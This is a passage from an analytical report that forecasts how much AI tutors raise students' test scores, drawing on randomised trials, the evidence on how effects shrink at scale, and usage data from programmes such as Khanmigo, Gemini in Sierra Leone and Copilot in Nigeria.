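Online tutoring by humans is another useful comparison, since it also reaches students through a screen. Kraft and colleagues found six studies of it, with an average effect of only 0.07 SD. Screens may not be the cause, because most of those studies took place during or after the pandemic, and the disadvantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features. In the Chicago-led trial, online tutoring seemed to work as well as tutoring in person.

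### Does the same thing happen outside education?

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), a study of nudges, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found an even larger fall. Nudges are small changes, such as reminders or reworded letters, that encourage people to do something without forcing them or paying them much. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In trials by two large American "nudge units", which work with government agencies, the average was 1.4 points across 126 trials covering 23 million people.

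DellaVigna and Linos had data on every trial the two units had run, including the failures. They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Sending a reminder doesn't require a government to train tutors or rearrange a school day, so the discount for scale can be large even when delivery is easy. In such cases the original effect was probably smaller than the journals suggested.

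The evidence of selective publication is weaker for tutoring, so it would be wrong to copy the 70% figure. But the nudge results show that a base rate drawn from published successes needs a large discount, while one drawn from a complete record of everything an organisation tried needs little or none.

In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the economist John List calls the loss of effect at scale a "voltage drop". He names five things to check before expanding a programme: whether the first result was a false positive, whether the early participants were typical, whether the conditions can be reproduced, whether the programme affects other people, and whether costs rise too fast. The first three match the explanations for tutoring. Effects on other people can be good or bad, as the Danish classmates illustrate. Software has an advantage on costs, because a company can add a student without finding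 another tutor.

### Comparing programmes and following one

The table of effects by size compares different programmes, which is weaker evidence than following one programme as it grows. Suppose reading programmes for six-year-olds gain 0.4 SD at any size and maths programmes for twelve-year-olds gain 0.2 SD at any size. If most small programmes teach reading and most large ones teach maths, the average effect will be lower for large programmes even though no programme became less effective as it grew. Researchers can adjust for subject and age, but not for things nobody recorded, such as the skill of the people in charge.

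Following one programme as it grows keeps its methods, and often its leaders, the same. The closest example in the post-pandemic research is the Chicago-led trial. In 2022–23, about 2,000 students took part in tutoring in Chicago and Fulton County, Georgia, and the UChicago Education Lab (2024) announced "large and positive" effects in maths. K-12 Dive put the gain at two-thirds of a school year, or about six months. A year later, when the trial had eight partners and included reading, the average gain was one to two months.

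The steep drop between the two averages may not be due to scale alone, because the schools differed as well as the programme sizes. Six of the eight partners were new to the analysis, and many sites were piloting their programmes and began only in the spring. In Saga's two earlier trials, which had the same provider and city, the effect rose from 0.18 to 0.40 SD. Neither comparison isolates the effect of growth. A better study would assign schools by lottery to a programme when it is small, do the same again after it has expanded, and use the same test both times.

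### How much to subtract

For human tutoring, a forecaster can apply the proportional fall that Kraft and colleagues found to the base rate of 0.29 SD:

- 400 to 999 students: 0.29 × (0.21 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.17 SD
- 1,000 students or more: 0.29 × (0.16 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.13 SD

The second figure is probably somewhat too high for a district setting up its own programme, because most of the post-pandemic results were between zero and 0.09 SD. A central forecast of 0.10 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.20 SD, fits both kinds of evidence better. A forecast for an 80-student pilot needs no scale discount.

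For an AI tutor, the starting point was the average of the human and software base rates. The software figure already draws on large studies in ordinary schools, so only the human half needs a scale discount. It may not need all of it, since an AI tutor avoids the hiring problems. Nobody has measured what share of the discount those problems cause, so it makes sense to calculate the forecast twice, once with the whole discount for programmes of 1,000 or more students and once with half of it:

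| How students will use the AI tutor | No discount (SD) | Half the discount (SD) | Whole discount (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In timetabled sessions with an adult present | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Alone in the evening | about 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A reasonable forecast for a large programme with timetabled sessions is therefore a gain of about 0.15 SD on a standardised test, enough to move an average student to the 56th percentile. For a product that students use alone, 0.07 to 0.10 SD is more realistic. These forecasts already allow for some students barely using the tutor, because they are based on average effects across all students assigned to tutoring, in programmes where attendance was often poor.

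## Comparing the forecast with randomised trials of AI tutors

Researchers have now run enough trials of AI tutors to check the forecast of about 0.15 SD for timetabled sessions, which was made without using those trials.

### The average of 14 trials

Contractor and Reyes looked for experiments on generative AI and learning that appeared between 2023 and 2026, and pooled the 14 that met their conditions. On average, access to AI raised scores by 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. They left their own trial out of the average. A study qualified if it:

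- gave students AI or no AI at random
- reported an effect size in standard deviations, or enough statistics to calculate one
- reported a standard error or confidence interval, or enough to work one out
- measured learning on a test that students took without AI
- compared AI with no AI, and not with a human tutor or structured hints
- had at least 50 participants
- studied students, and not working professionals or online volunteers

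The rule about tests matters most for a forecast, because it excludes assisted performance.

The average of 0.19 SD falls between the base rates of 0.13 SD for software and 0.29 SD for human tutoring. But those base rates come from standardised or independent tests, whereas most of the 14 trials tested students on what they had just studied. On similarly narrow tests, older software averaged 0.73 SD and human tutoring 0.84 SD. By that comparison, students gained much less from access to AI than from either. Many of the trials lasted only one session or a week, however, so students spent far less time with the AI than they would in a term of tutoring.

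Small trials again have larger effects. The unweighted average effect is about 0.36 SD for the seven trials with fewer than 200 students and about 0.1 SD for the seven larger ones. Trial size may not be the cause, since four of the small trials involved medical or dental students. The pattern is still a reason to expect less than 0.19 SD from a large programme.

If the 14 trials are weighted about equally, the width of the confidence interval implies that their results have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The result of a new trial could then easily fall anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6 SD.

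In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, the 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. The AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher on a ten-question test a week later, though the later result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Contractor and Reyes compare their 0.28 SD with the 0.29 SD for human tutoring, but the first test was very narrow, with five questions on half an hour's reading. Some students, more of them in the AI group, also broke the rules during that test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so 0.21 SD is the more trustworthy figure.

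Contractor and Reyes also asked students to guess how much AI helps. Students who had worked without it thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the true gain was 3.9 points. Students who had worked with AI guessed 3.0 points. Forecasters should therefore be wary of predictions from people who haven't tried the tool on the task.

### Six contrasting trials

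The table compares six trials. Two are large university trials that reached opposite conclusions in the autumn of 2026. Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a chatbot at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested tools that instructors had designed for their own courses (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*).

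| Trial | Students | Length | Comparison | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, physics | Under 200 | One lesson with AI, one without | Active-learning class | Test on that lesson, straight afterwards | Very large |
| Turkey, maths | Nearly 1,000 | Four 90-minute sessions | Practice with textbooks | Exam on the practised material | −0.19 with plain GPT-4, −0.01 with safeguards |
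| Nigeria, English | 759 | Twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks | No extra sessions | Researchers' test and school exam | 0.31 overall, 0.24 in English, 0.21 on school exam |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763 | Eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | Curriculum-aligned test by an outside firm | 0.258 |
| Maryland, many subjects | 2,379 | One semester | Courses without the chatbot | Final grades | −0.37 within the same course, −0.29 overall |
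| 19 universities, applied science and maths | 7,200 | One term per class | Classes that waited a term | Mostly proctored exams | 0.32 by student, 0.26 by class |

### Better practice, worse exams

The Turkish trial, by Bastani and colleagues, is the standard warning against treating assisted performance as learning. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) describes the students as ninth- to eleventh-graders preparing for a maths exam. With plain GPT-4, they did better during practice but 17% worse on the exam. Contractor and Reyes convert that fall to 0.19 SD, which sounds much smaller but would still cancel out the average gain from AI access.

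The version with safeguards, which gave teacher-written hints, avoided that harm but didn't raise exam scores either. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have stopped trying once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the trial randomised the interface, not how students thought, so it can't show why the two versions had different results.

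One of the 14 pooled trials found an even wider gap. In that trial, 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions. Those with an AI coding tool did 1.67 SD better during training than those without it, but the two groups scored about the same on a test taken without the tool immediately afterwards.

Contractor and Reyes read their students' chat logs to see who had learned. About 61% of AI users asked only for explanations or feedback, 9% had the AI do the work, and most of the rest did both. The students who had the AI do the work handed in essays 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing unaided, they had lost that lead, and their test scores were if anything slightly lower than those of students without AI. But this group contained only about six students, and they had chosen to work that way.

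Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer students towards different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four, steering students away from copying raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the Turkish trial, the difference between the two versions was 0.18 SD, about as large as the average benefit of AI access.

Restrictions don't always help, though. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomised 334 university students preparing for an exam with a financial reward. Students who could use the AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the textbook. For students who had to read alone for ten minutes first, the gain was 0.13 SD. People with a strong reason to learn may not need a restriction to stop them copying.

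Students doing routine homework have less reason to learn from it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows a commercial learning platform for almost three years after ChatGPT appeared and concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The study is observational, so its evidence is weaker than the Turkish trial's, but it covers millions of ordinary interactions.

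### Teacher-led lessons in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The two African trials are the best evidence that AI tutoring can work in ordinary schools. In both, pairs of students shared a computer or tablet, and teachers started each session and kept students on task.

In Nigeria, the World Bank team invited first-year senior secondary students at nine schools in Benin City to join an after-school English programme, and held a lottery among the 52% who were interested. The students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. The English result of 0.24 SD is more relevant than the headline 0.31 SD, which also counts questions about AI and digital skills. (The abstract gives 0.23.)

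The effect was nearly as large, at 0.21 SD, on the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered the whole year's material. By contrast, the effect in the Cognitive Tutor studies was about two-thirds smaller on the broader test. The Nigerian exam was broader than the researchers' test but less independent than a national exam, because it followed the same school curriculum as the sessions.

Part of the gain may have come from extra study time. Students attended 72% of the sessions on average, which gave them about 13 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room. The trial had no third group that received the same hours without AI, so its results don't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra teaching.

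The World Bank team also found that each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of 0.031 SD, and used this to predict a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 SD over a full school year. That range includes Bloom's two sigma, but the prediction assumes that later sessions help as much as the first twelve. Even Mindspark raised maths scores by only 0.37 SD in four and a half months.

Extra study time can't explain the Sierra Leone result, because Gemini replaced part of the normal maths lessons. Google and its partner Fab AI randomised classrooms within 12 schools and gave both groups of teachers the same training. Students in the Gemini classrooms used it for about 15 hours on average, and the researchers estimate an effect of 0.38 SD for those who completed the planned 12 hours. Google built Gemini and helped run the trial, but an outside firm scored the tests without knowing which students had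 used it.

The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of prior attainment, so a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD and one who started the same distance below gained only 0.06 SD. Effects in Nigeria were also larger for students with higher prior attainment. A district that wants an AI tutor for its weakest students should therefore forecast a smaller gain than the average. With Mindspark, however, weaker students had gained as much as stronger ones, perhaps because the software chose work at their level.

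### Three results from universities

The Harvard trial had the most impressive result of the six. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, each student took one lesson with the AI tutor and one in class, with half starting with the tutor and half starting in class. Commentators usually quote the effect as 0.73 to 1.3 SD. A weak comparison can't explain the effect, because active-learning classes are among the better ways to teach physics. Contractor and Reyes left the trial out of their average for that reason.

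The test is a more likely explanation, because it covered a single lesson that students had just finished. Dividing the effect by three, as the Cognitive Tutor studies suggest, would give 0.24 to 0.43 SD on a broad test if a whole course of such lessons worked as well as the first. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers scheduled the sessions at home and supervised them over Zoom, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*.

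*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) recounts that Maryland's provost asked for a trial of a course chatbot before offering it to all 40,000 students. A lottery gave the chatbot to 15 of 30 instructors, whose students could choose whether to use it. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor selected. Comparing sections of the same course, Liu and colleagues report that access lowered grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. Of the two grade estimates, the abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD fall.

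In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, objects that only about 15% of students with access ever tried the tool, and that 40% of those had a single session. The tool also answered questions directly by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. Bartanen thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds alone.

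A rough calculation supports the objection. If the chatbot affected only the 15% of students who used it, an average fall of 0.37 SD across all students would require a loss of about 2.5 SD per user (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That is implausibly large for the effect of asking a chatbot a few questions.

Access to an official chatbot could have affected students in another way, for example by encouraging them to use other AI tools for their coursework, but differences between instructors seem at least as likely an explanation. Instructors vary in how strictly they grade and how much they use the course website, and a lottery among only 30 of them can easily produce uneven groups. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, though it does give good reason to think that students may ignore a chatbot nobody asks them to use.

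Li and colleagues also randomised classes, but they compared each class's scores with its results from earlier years, which removes lasting differences between instructors. The instructors built practice tutors, coaching agents and simulated business meetings, with technical help from the researchers. Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), but engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change.

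The gains are encouraging because students took the exams without AI after a full term. But the instructors had chosen to take part, and an instructor who spends weeks redesigning a course may improve it in ways that have little to do with AI. The researchers also dropped classes whose teaching or exams had changed substantially, which could have made the two groups less comparable. Li and colleagues credit the gains to letting instructors design the tools. Maryland's instructors could also adjust their chatbot, but few changed the default.

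### AI that helps a human tutor

Some products advise a human tutor instead of teaching students directly. One of these, Tutor CoPilot, suggests replies during online sessions. Students whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, which is roughly 0.08 SD if about half of students normally do. Oreopoulos and colleagues note that the gains were largest with lower-rated tutors, and that tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

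In another design, a human checks what the AI writes. No More Marking describes a trial in five British secondary schools that used Eedi, an online maths platform. Students who got a question wrong received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's LearnLM model. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that a human tutor supervised LearnLM's messages and approved 76.4% of them with little or no editing. Students' success rate on the next topic was 66% with LearnLM, 61% with human tutors and 56% with hints.

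A reader of Eedi's newsletter pointed out that the uncertainty ranges for LearnLM and the human tutors overlap, so the difference between them may be chance. The ten-point lead over pre-written hints is more interesting because older computer tutors relied on such hints. It suggests that conversation can improve on them, contrary to VanLehn's plateau. But the trial had only 165 students and measured success on the platform, not on an outside exam.

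### Why the results differ

Differences in test breadth probably explain most of the gap between the Harvard trial's result and the others. They can't explain the negative effects, because a broader test usually shrinks a gain without turning it into a loss.

The comparison group matters most when a school already has good software. Oreopoulos and colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee the same maths program, with or without an AI tutor, for one class period in March 2026. Some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these students, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on a question like the ones they had practised first. That difference is roughly 0.06 SD on a single right-or-wrong question, and it was only marginally significant. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the AI tutor produced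 no clear gain. One class period is very little practice, but a district that already pays for good software should expect a chatbot to add much less than 0.19 SD.

The same caution applies when both groups have AI. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a programming course in which every student had an AI tutor and half also had practice problems that adapted to their progress. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam. That difference measures the effect of adaptive sequencing, and the effect of the tutor itself could be larger or smaller.

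Supervision seems to help mainly by getting students to use the tool. The Harvard, Nigerian and Sierra Leonean students all had scheduled sessions and supervision, while the Maryland students had neither. But the Turkish students also practised in organised sessions, and those with plain GPT-4 still did worse on the exam. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* similarly finds that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement.

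The kind of help students asked for may matter more. In Sierra Leone, 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers, and 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a solution. In Maryland, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The two trials categorised conversations differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the Sierra Leonean students were clearly doing more of the work themselves.

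Trial length explains the least of the variation in results. The effect was 0.28 SD after 35 minutes of study and 0.258 SD after eight weeks, and the two semester-long trials had opposite results. Only the Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low followed students long enough to show whether gains build up over years, and many of its students rarely used the tutor.

### Would newer models do better?

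A promoter could object that these trials tested obsolete models. The Turkish and Nigerian trials used GPT-4, and the students in Maryland and in Contractor and Reyes's trial at Middlebury College had GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics and can follow a student's reasoning more closely, so results from 2024 could understate what an AI tutor can do today.

However, the main problem in most of the disappointing trials was that students copied answers or didn't open the tool, not that the explanations were wrong or clumsy. A more capable model gives better explanations, but it also does homework better, which makes copying more tempting. Google itself warns that better accuracy and explanations won't be enough to help students who start behind, and suspects that motivation and reading skills are the main barriers.

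The few results from newer models show no obvious jump in effect size. The Sierra Leone trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three, and its effect of 0.258 SD is almost the same as the 0.24 SD for English in the Nigerian trial of GPT-4. The subjects and tests were different, so the comparison rules out only a very large improvement.

*StudentBench* (2026) adds new models to an ongoing study as they come out. It compares AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring, using questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. Both kinds of tutor could see a student's earlier mistakes but not the questions on the final test. The study concludes that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

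"Equivalent" here means that the two differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations of students' gains. That margin is wide when the average effect of human tutoring is only 0.29 SD, even allowing for the different standard deviations of gains and scores. An AI tutor could be noticeably worse than a human one and still count as equivalent. But the result makes it unlikely that current AI tutors are several times better than human ones, as Khan's two-sigma promise would require.

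Another recent trial found a larger effect than the forecast. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students revising for GCSE science exams, which English pupils take at about 16, scored 0.33 SD higher with access to Medly, an AI tutoring platform, than students who revised as usual. But 31% of the students who took the first test missed the second, and more dropped out from the control group than from the Medly group. The true effect could be larger or smaller, depending on which students left.

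### Adjusting the forecast

The forecast for timetabled sessions can stay at roughly 0.15 SD. The 14 trials average 0.19 SD, but a forecaster has to convert that figure to a broader test before comparing it with the forecast. The converted effect is about 0.17 SD if it shrinks as little as it did in Nigeria, from 0.24 to 0.21 SD, and 0.06 SD if it shrinks by two-thirds, as with Cognitive Tutor. The forecast is near the top of that range, but the trials include many short sessions with plain chatbots, which should do worse than a well-run programme.

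The forecast should be different for some products. Where teachers lead the sessions and students would otherwise learn little, as in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, 0.20 SD is reasonable. For a chatbot added to good practice software, 0.05 SD is a better starting point. If a product readily gives students the answers to their exercises, the plausible range should extend down to about −0.2 SD, the loss in the Turkish trial.

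## Accounting for how much people use the tool

The forecast of 0.15 SD for timetabled sessions assumes a typical amount of use. Use varies widely between schools, so a district that knows how many hours its students will practise can make a better forecast by using that figure instead of the average. The Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low is the best source for this because it ran for two years and recorded what students did with the tutor.

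### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

The trial took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, between 2024 and 2026. Students who score below grade level attend a daily remedial maths session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers picked one or two of the three grades by lottery. Students in those grades spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy, which set exercises to match their latest MAP scores. They could open Khanmigo with one click. It replies with hints and questions about the problem on the screen rather than giving answers.

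The other grades kept their usual remedial sessions, and 14 of the 18 schools used software such as Waggle or IXL in at least some of those sessions. Attendance was about 94% in both groups, so the trial compares Khanmigo with the usual sessions over the same amount of maths time.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of practice per assigned student | 5.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Effect of assignment on MAP scores, per school year (SD) | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
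| Implied effect of a full year of participation (SD) | 0.024 | 0.142 | 0.089 |

Only the second-year effect was significant at the 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.16 SD. The improvement between the two years could easily be due to chance.

The last row of the table adjusts for how long students stayed in the remedial sessions. Students leave when their scores improve, and by spring 2026 about 40% of the Khanmigo group had left. Comparing only the students who remained would have understated the program's effect, because those it helped most would have gone. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept everyone in the analysis and divided the result, 0.084 SD, by the roughly 60% of the year that students spent in the sessions, which gives about 0.14 SD. If students kept some benefit after leaving, that figure is too high.

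In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan argues that 0.14 SD is the number to focus on and that 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the benefit. The 0.14 figure is right for a student who will attend all year, but a district forecasting the average score of everyone who starts the programme should use 0.08 SD.

The licence cost about $15 per student per year. Saga's human tutoring had a larger effect, but it cost at least $3,500. The $15 excludes the researchers' help running the programme and the cost of staff, because the district was already paying people to run the sessions. Even so, 0.08 SD is a good return for a school that already has the sessions in its timetable.

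### What students typed

Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year to records of the exercises they attempted. Although 96% of students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. (An exercise session here is the time between starting one exercise and starting the next.)

| Kind of message | Share |
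|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

One student asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Short answers are harder to judge than a request like that. Khanmigo's questions invite brief replies, so a student who types only a number may be thinking hard or guessing.

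When students did write to Khanmigo after a mistake, they typically sent three messages, so the main difficulty was getting them to start. Timetabled sessions seem to have helped. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of all students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, compared with 96% in the trial. But "engage" may mean more than sending one message, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

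### Did the AI contribute anything?

The trial can't show whether the AI contributed anything, because the lottery changed several things at once. Students practised on a different program, at a level set by their own test scores, and had an AI tutor. A third group using Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off would have isolated the AI's effect, but the trial didn't have one.

Oreopoulos and Low think most of the gain came from the practice, partly because students used the tutor so little. They also found that students who mastered more skills per week scored higher at the end of term, while the number of chats made no difference after accounting for skills mastered. This second argument is weaker than it looks. If chatting helped students master skills, accounting for skills mastered would hide that benefit. Students also chose how much to chat, and those who chatted most may have been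 the most stuck.

Another approach is to compare the gain with the same platform's effect without AI. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026) uses three years of data on more than 200,000 American students in districts that licensed Khan Academy. Classes that practised for 6.6 hours a year (about 11 minutes a week) scored 0.031 SD higher than they would have with no practice, a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour.

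That study wasn't a randomised trial, but it was designed to avoid crediting the software with gains that came from keener students. In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, Yamkovenko and four co-authors measured each student's exposure by the average practice time of their classmates, leaving out the student's own. They also compared the same teachers in years when their classes practised more and years when they practised less. Reading scores didn't rise in the years when maths practice did, which makes a general improvement in teaching a less likely explanation for the maths gains. Schools could still have improved their maths teaching in other ways in the same years. Two of the five authors work for Khan Academy, and a third advises it.

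The Khanmigo trial's second-year return was about 0.0078 SD per hour, higher than the average return to practice of 0.0047. But Eames and colleagues found a return of up to 0.0086 in classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently, so supervised daily sessions could explain the difference even if the AI had no effect. The trial's estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.016 SD per hour, which is compatible with Khanmigo adding nothing or doubling the average return.

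The choice of test also raises some doubt. Khan Academy used students' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may have prepared them better for MAP than for other tests. Oreopoulos and Low also registered Tennessee's state exam as a main outcome, but their August 2026 paper doesn't yet include those results.

### Multiplying hours by the return per hour

A forecaster can combine use and effectiveness in one formula:

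effect = hours used × return per hour

For the second year of the Khanmigo trial, this gives 10.8 × 0.0078, or about 0.08 SD. The match proves nothing, since the return came from dividing the effect by the hours in the first place. The formula becomes useful when a forecaster applies it to a different number of hours:

| Practice per student | Hours a year | Effect at 0.0047 SD per hour | Effect at 0.0078 SD per hour |
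|---|---|---|---|
| Typical American class using Khan Academy | 6.6 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Khanmigo trial, second year | 10.8 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Recommended 30 minutes a week for 36 weeks | 18 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| About 80 minutes a week for 36 weeks | 47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The last row shows how much practice it would take to match the 0.37 SD gain that Mindspark achieved in Delhi. A daily session of 25 to 40 minutes adds up to more than two hours a week, so Hamilton County's timetable allowed 47 hours a year. But assemblies, tests and staff absences took up much of that time, and students in the Khanmigo group averaged half an hour of practice a week. A two-sigma gain would take about 256 hours, or 14 years at the recommended pace.

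The formula can also check the earlier forecasts. At 0.0078 SD per hour, a gain of 0.15 SD needs about 19 hours of practice a year, averaged over every student assigned to the programme. That is slightly more than Khan Academy recommends and nearly twice what Hamilton County achieved in its better year. A district should keep the 0.15 SD forecast only if it can expect that much practice. If its sessions are likely to run as they did in Tennessee, 0.08 SD is the better forecast.

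The forecast of 0.07 to 0.10 SD for a product that students use alone requires 9 to 13 hours of practice. Classes in districts that had paid for Khan Academy averaged less than seven hours, and students at home with no teacher present will probably practise less than that. Unless usage data show more practice, 0.03 SD is a more realistic forecast.

The return per hour must come from a broad test. Extrapolating from Contractor and Reyes's 0.28 SD gain after 35 minutes of study would give nearly 0.5 SD per hour, or a two-sigma gain in just over four hours.

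### Why the return may change

The 47-hour figure assumes that students learn as much in the last hour as in the first. Eames and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship, which surprised co-author Emma Brunskill, who had expected students to need a minimum amount of practice before they benefited at all. But she notes in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that the data cover only about zero to 30 hours a year, so 47 hours is well outside the range.

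An experiment in Russia suggests that the return to extra software time can fall quickly. *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (2023), by Bettinger and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with about 6,000 third-graders. Software practice helped at 45 minutes a week, but doubling it to 90 minutes produced no larger effect. One possible reason is that students who lack an earlier skill keep practising without improving, which researchers call wheel-spinning. Extra software time may also replace useful lessons.

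The Khanmigo trial shows weak signs of the same problem. Among students present in both years, those who started using the program in the second year gained 0.22 SD that year, compared with 0.09 SD for those in their second year of using it. Oreopoulos and Low treat this comparison as exploratory because the group was small and included only students who still needed remedial help.

The return can also be much higher in a different setting. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, that all had access to Khan Academy. Twenty-four of the schools, chosen by lottery, also got a staff member whose only job was to make sure students practised, which meant fixing internet connections, protecting the weekly sessions from other demands and supervising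 the students. Practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and over 31 weeks maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation.

The extra practice came to about 21 hours. At the Tennessee rate, that would have produced a gain of 0.16 SD, so the gain per hour in India was nearly three times as high. The staff probably improved the quality of practice as well as the amount. The students' alternative may also have been weaker, as it was in the Mindspark trial. A forecaster should therefore use the gain per hour measured in schools like the ones in the forecast.

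Eames and colleagues found that higher achievers benefited most from Khan Academy, partly because they practised more and got through more skills. When the researchers measured use by skills mastered instead of time spent, weaker and stronger students benefited more equally. Brunskill therefore advises teachers to track progress through the material rather than minutes.

### The 5 percent problem

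Vendors often report results only for students who used the product as recommended. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt lists four such results for maths programs: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. In the Khan Academy study, only 4.7% of students practised for the recommended 30 minutes a week. If those students gained 0.26 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across all students would be 0.012 SD.

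The other 95% probably gain a little, since Eames and colleagues found benefits even at low levels of practice. A bigger concern is that 0.26 SD may be too high even for the heavy users. Students who practise every week tend to be more motivated or have more committed teachers, so they might have gained more than other students even with a paper workbook. Eames and colleagues project a gain of only 0.085 SD for the same platform and the same 30 minutes a week. The two studies used different data, but the comparison suggests that as much as two-thirds of the 0.26 SD may come from existing differences between heavy users and other students.

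The 0.14 SD from the Khanmigo trial also describes participants, but it doesn't have this flaw because Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by comparing grades chosen by lottery rather than heavy and light users.

### Can adults get students to use it more?

Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested whether a person could get young children to use an AI reading tutor. They ran one randomised trial in after-school programmes and another in two schools, with about 350 children in total. All the children were supposed to use the software for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The provider says students typically need at least half an hour a week to start benefiting. Some children also had a human tutor, who checked in with them, encouraged them and sorted out technical problems, but didn't teach reading.

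Without that encouragement, 39% of children in one trial and 47% in the other never used the software, and average use was 2 and 5 minutes a week. The human tutors added about 1 minute a week in the after-school programmes and 4 in the schools. Children with tutors read 71% and 80% more stories, but their reading scores didn't improve.

These trials added too little use to show that extra use is worthless. Use was so low to begin with that an 80% increase added very little. Even in the schools, the human tutors added only about 98 minutes over the whole study. At 0.0078 SD per hour, that would raise scores by 0.013 SD, which is far too small for a trial of 181 children to detect. The rate comes from maths and may not apply to reading, but it would have to be many times higher for the trial to detect an effect.

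Human tutoring also suffers from low use. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, 2026) reports a Toronto trial that offered struggling students a free weekly video call with a volunteer who would help with their Khan Academy exercises. In the first year, 45% of those offered a tutor attended at least one session. The researchers then replaced the sign-up process with a single form and a standing weekly appointment, and the share rose to 83%. But weekly attendance stayed below half, and the offer added only about 10 minutes of practice a week. The estimated effect on maths scores was 0.055 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.20.

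The Indian programme raised use far more than either of these. It put a full-time person in each school and made practice a compulsory part of the timetable, so use didn't depend on families or children choosing to attend. A licence fee can be a poor guide to the cost of a result because it may not cover this kind of staffing.

### Scoring Khan's prediction

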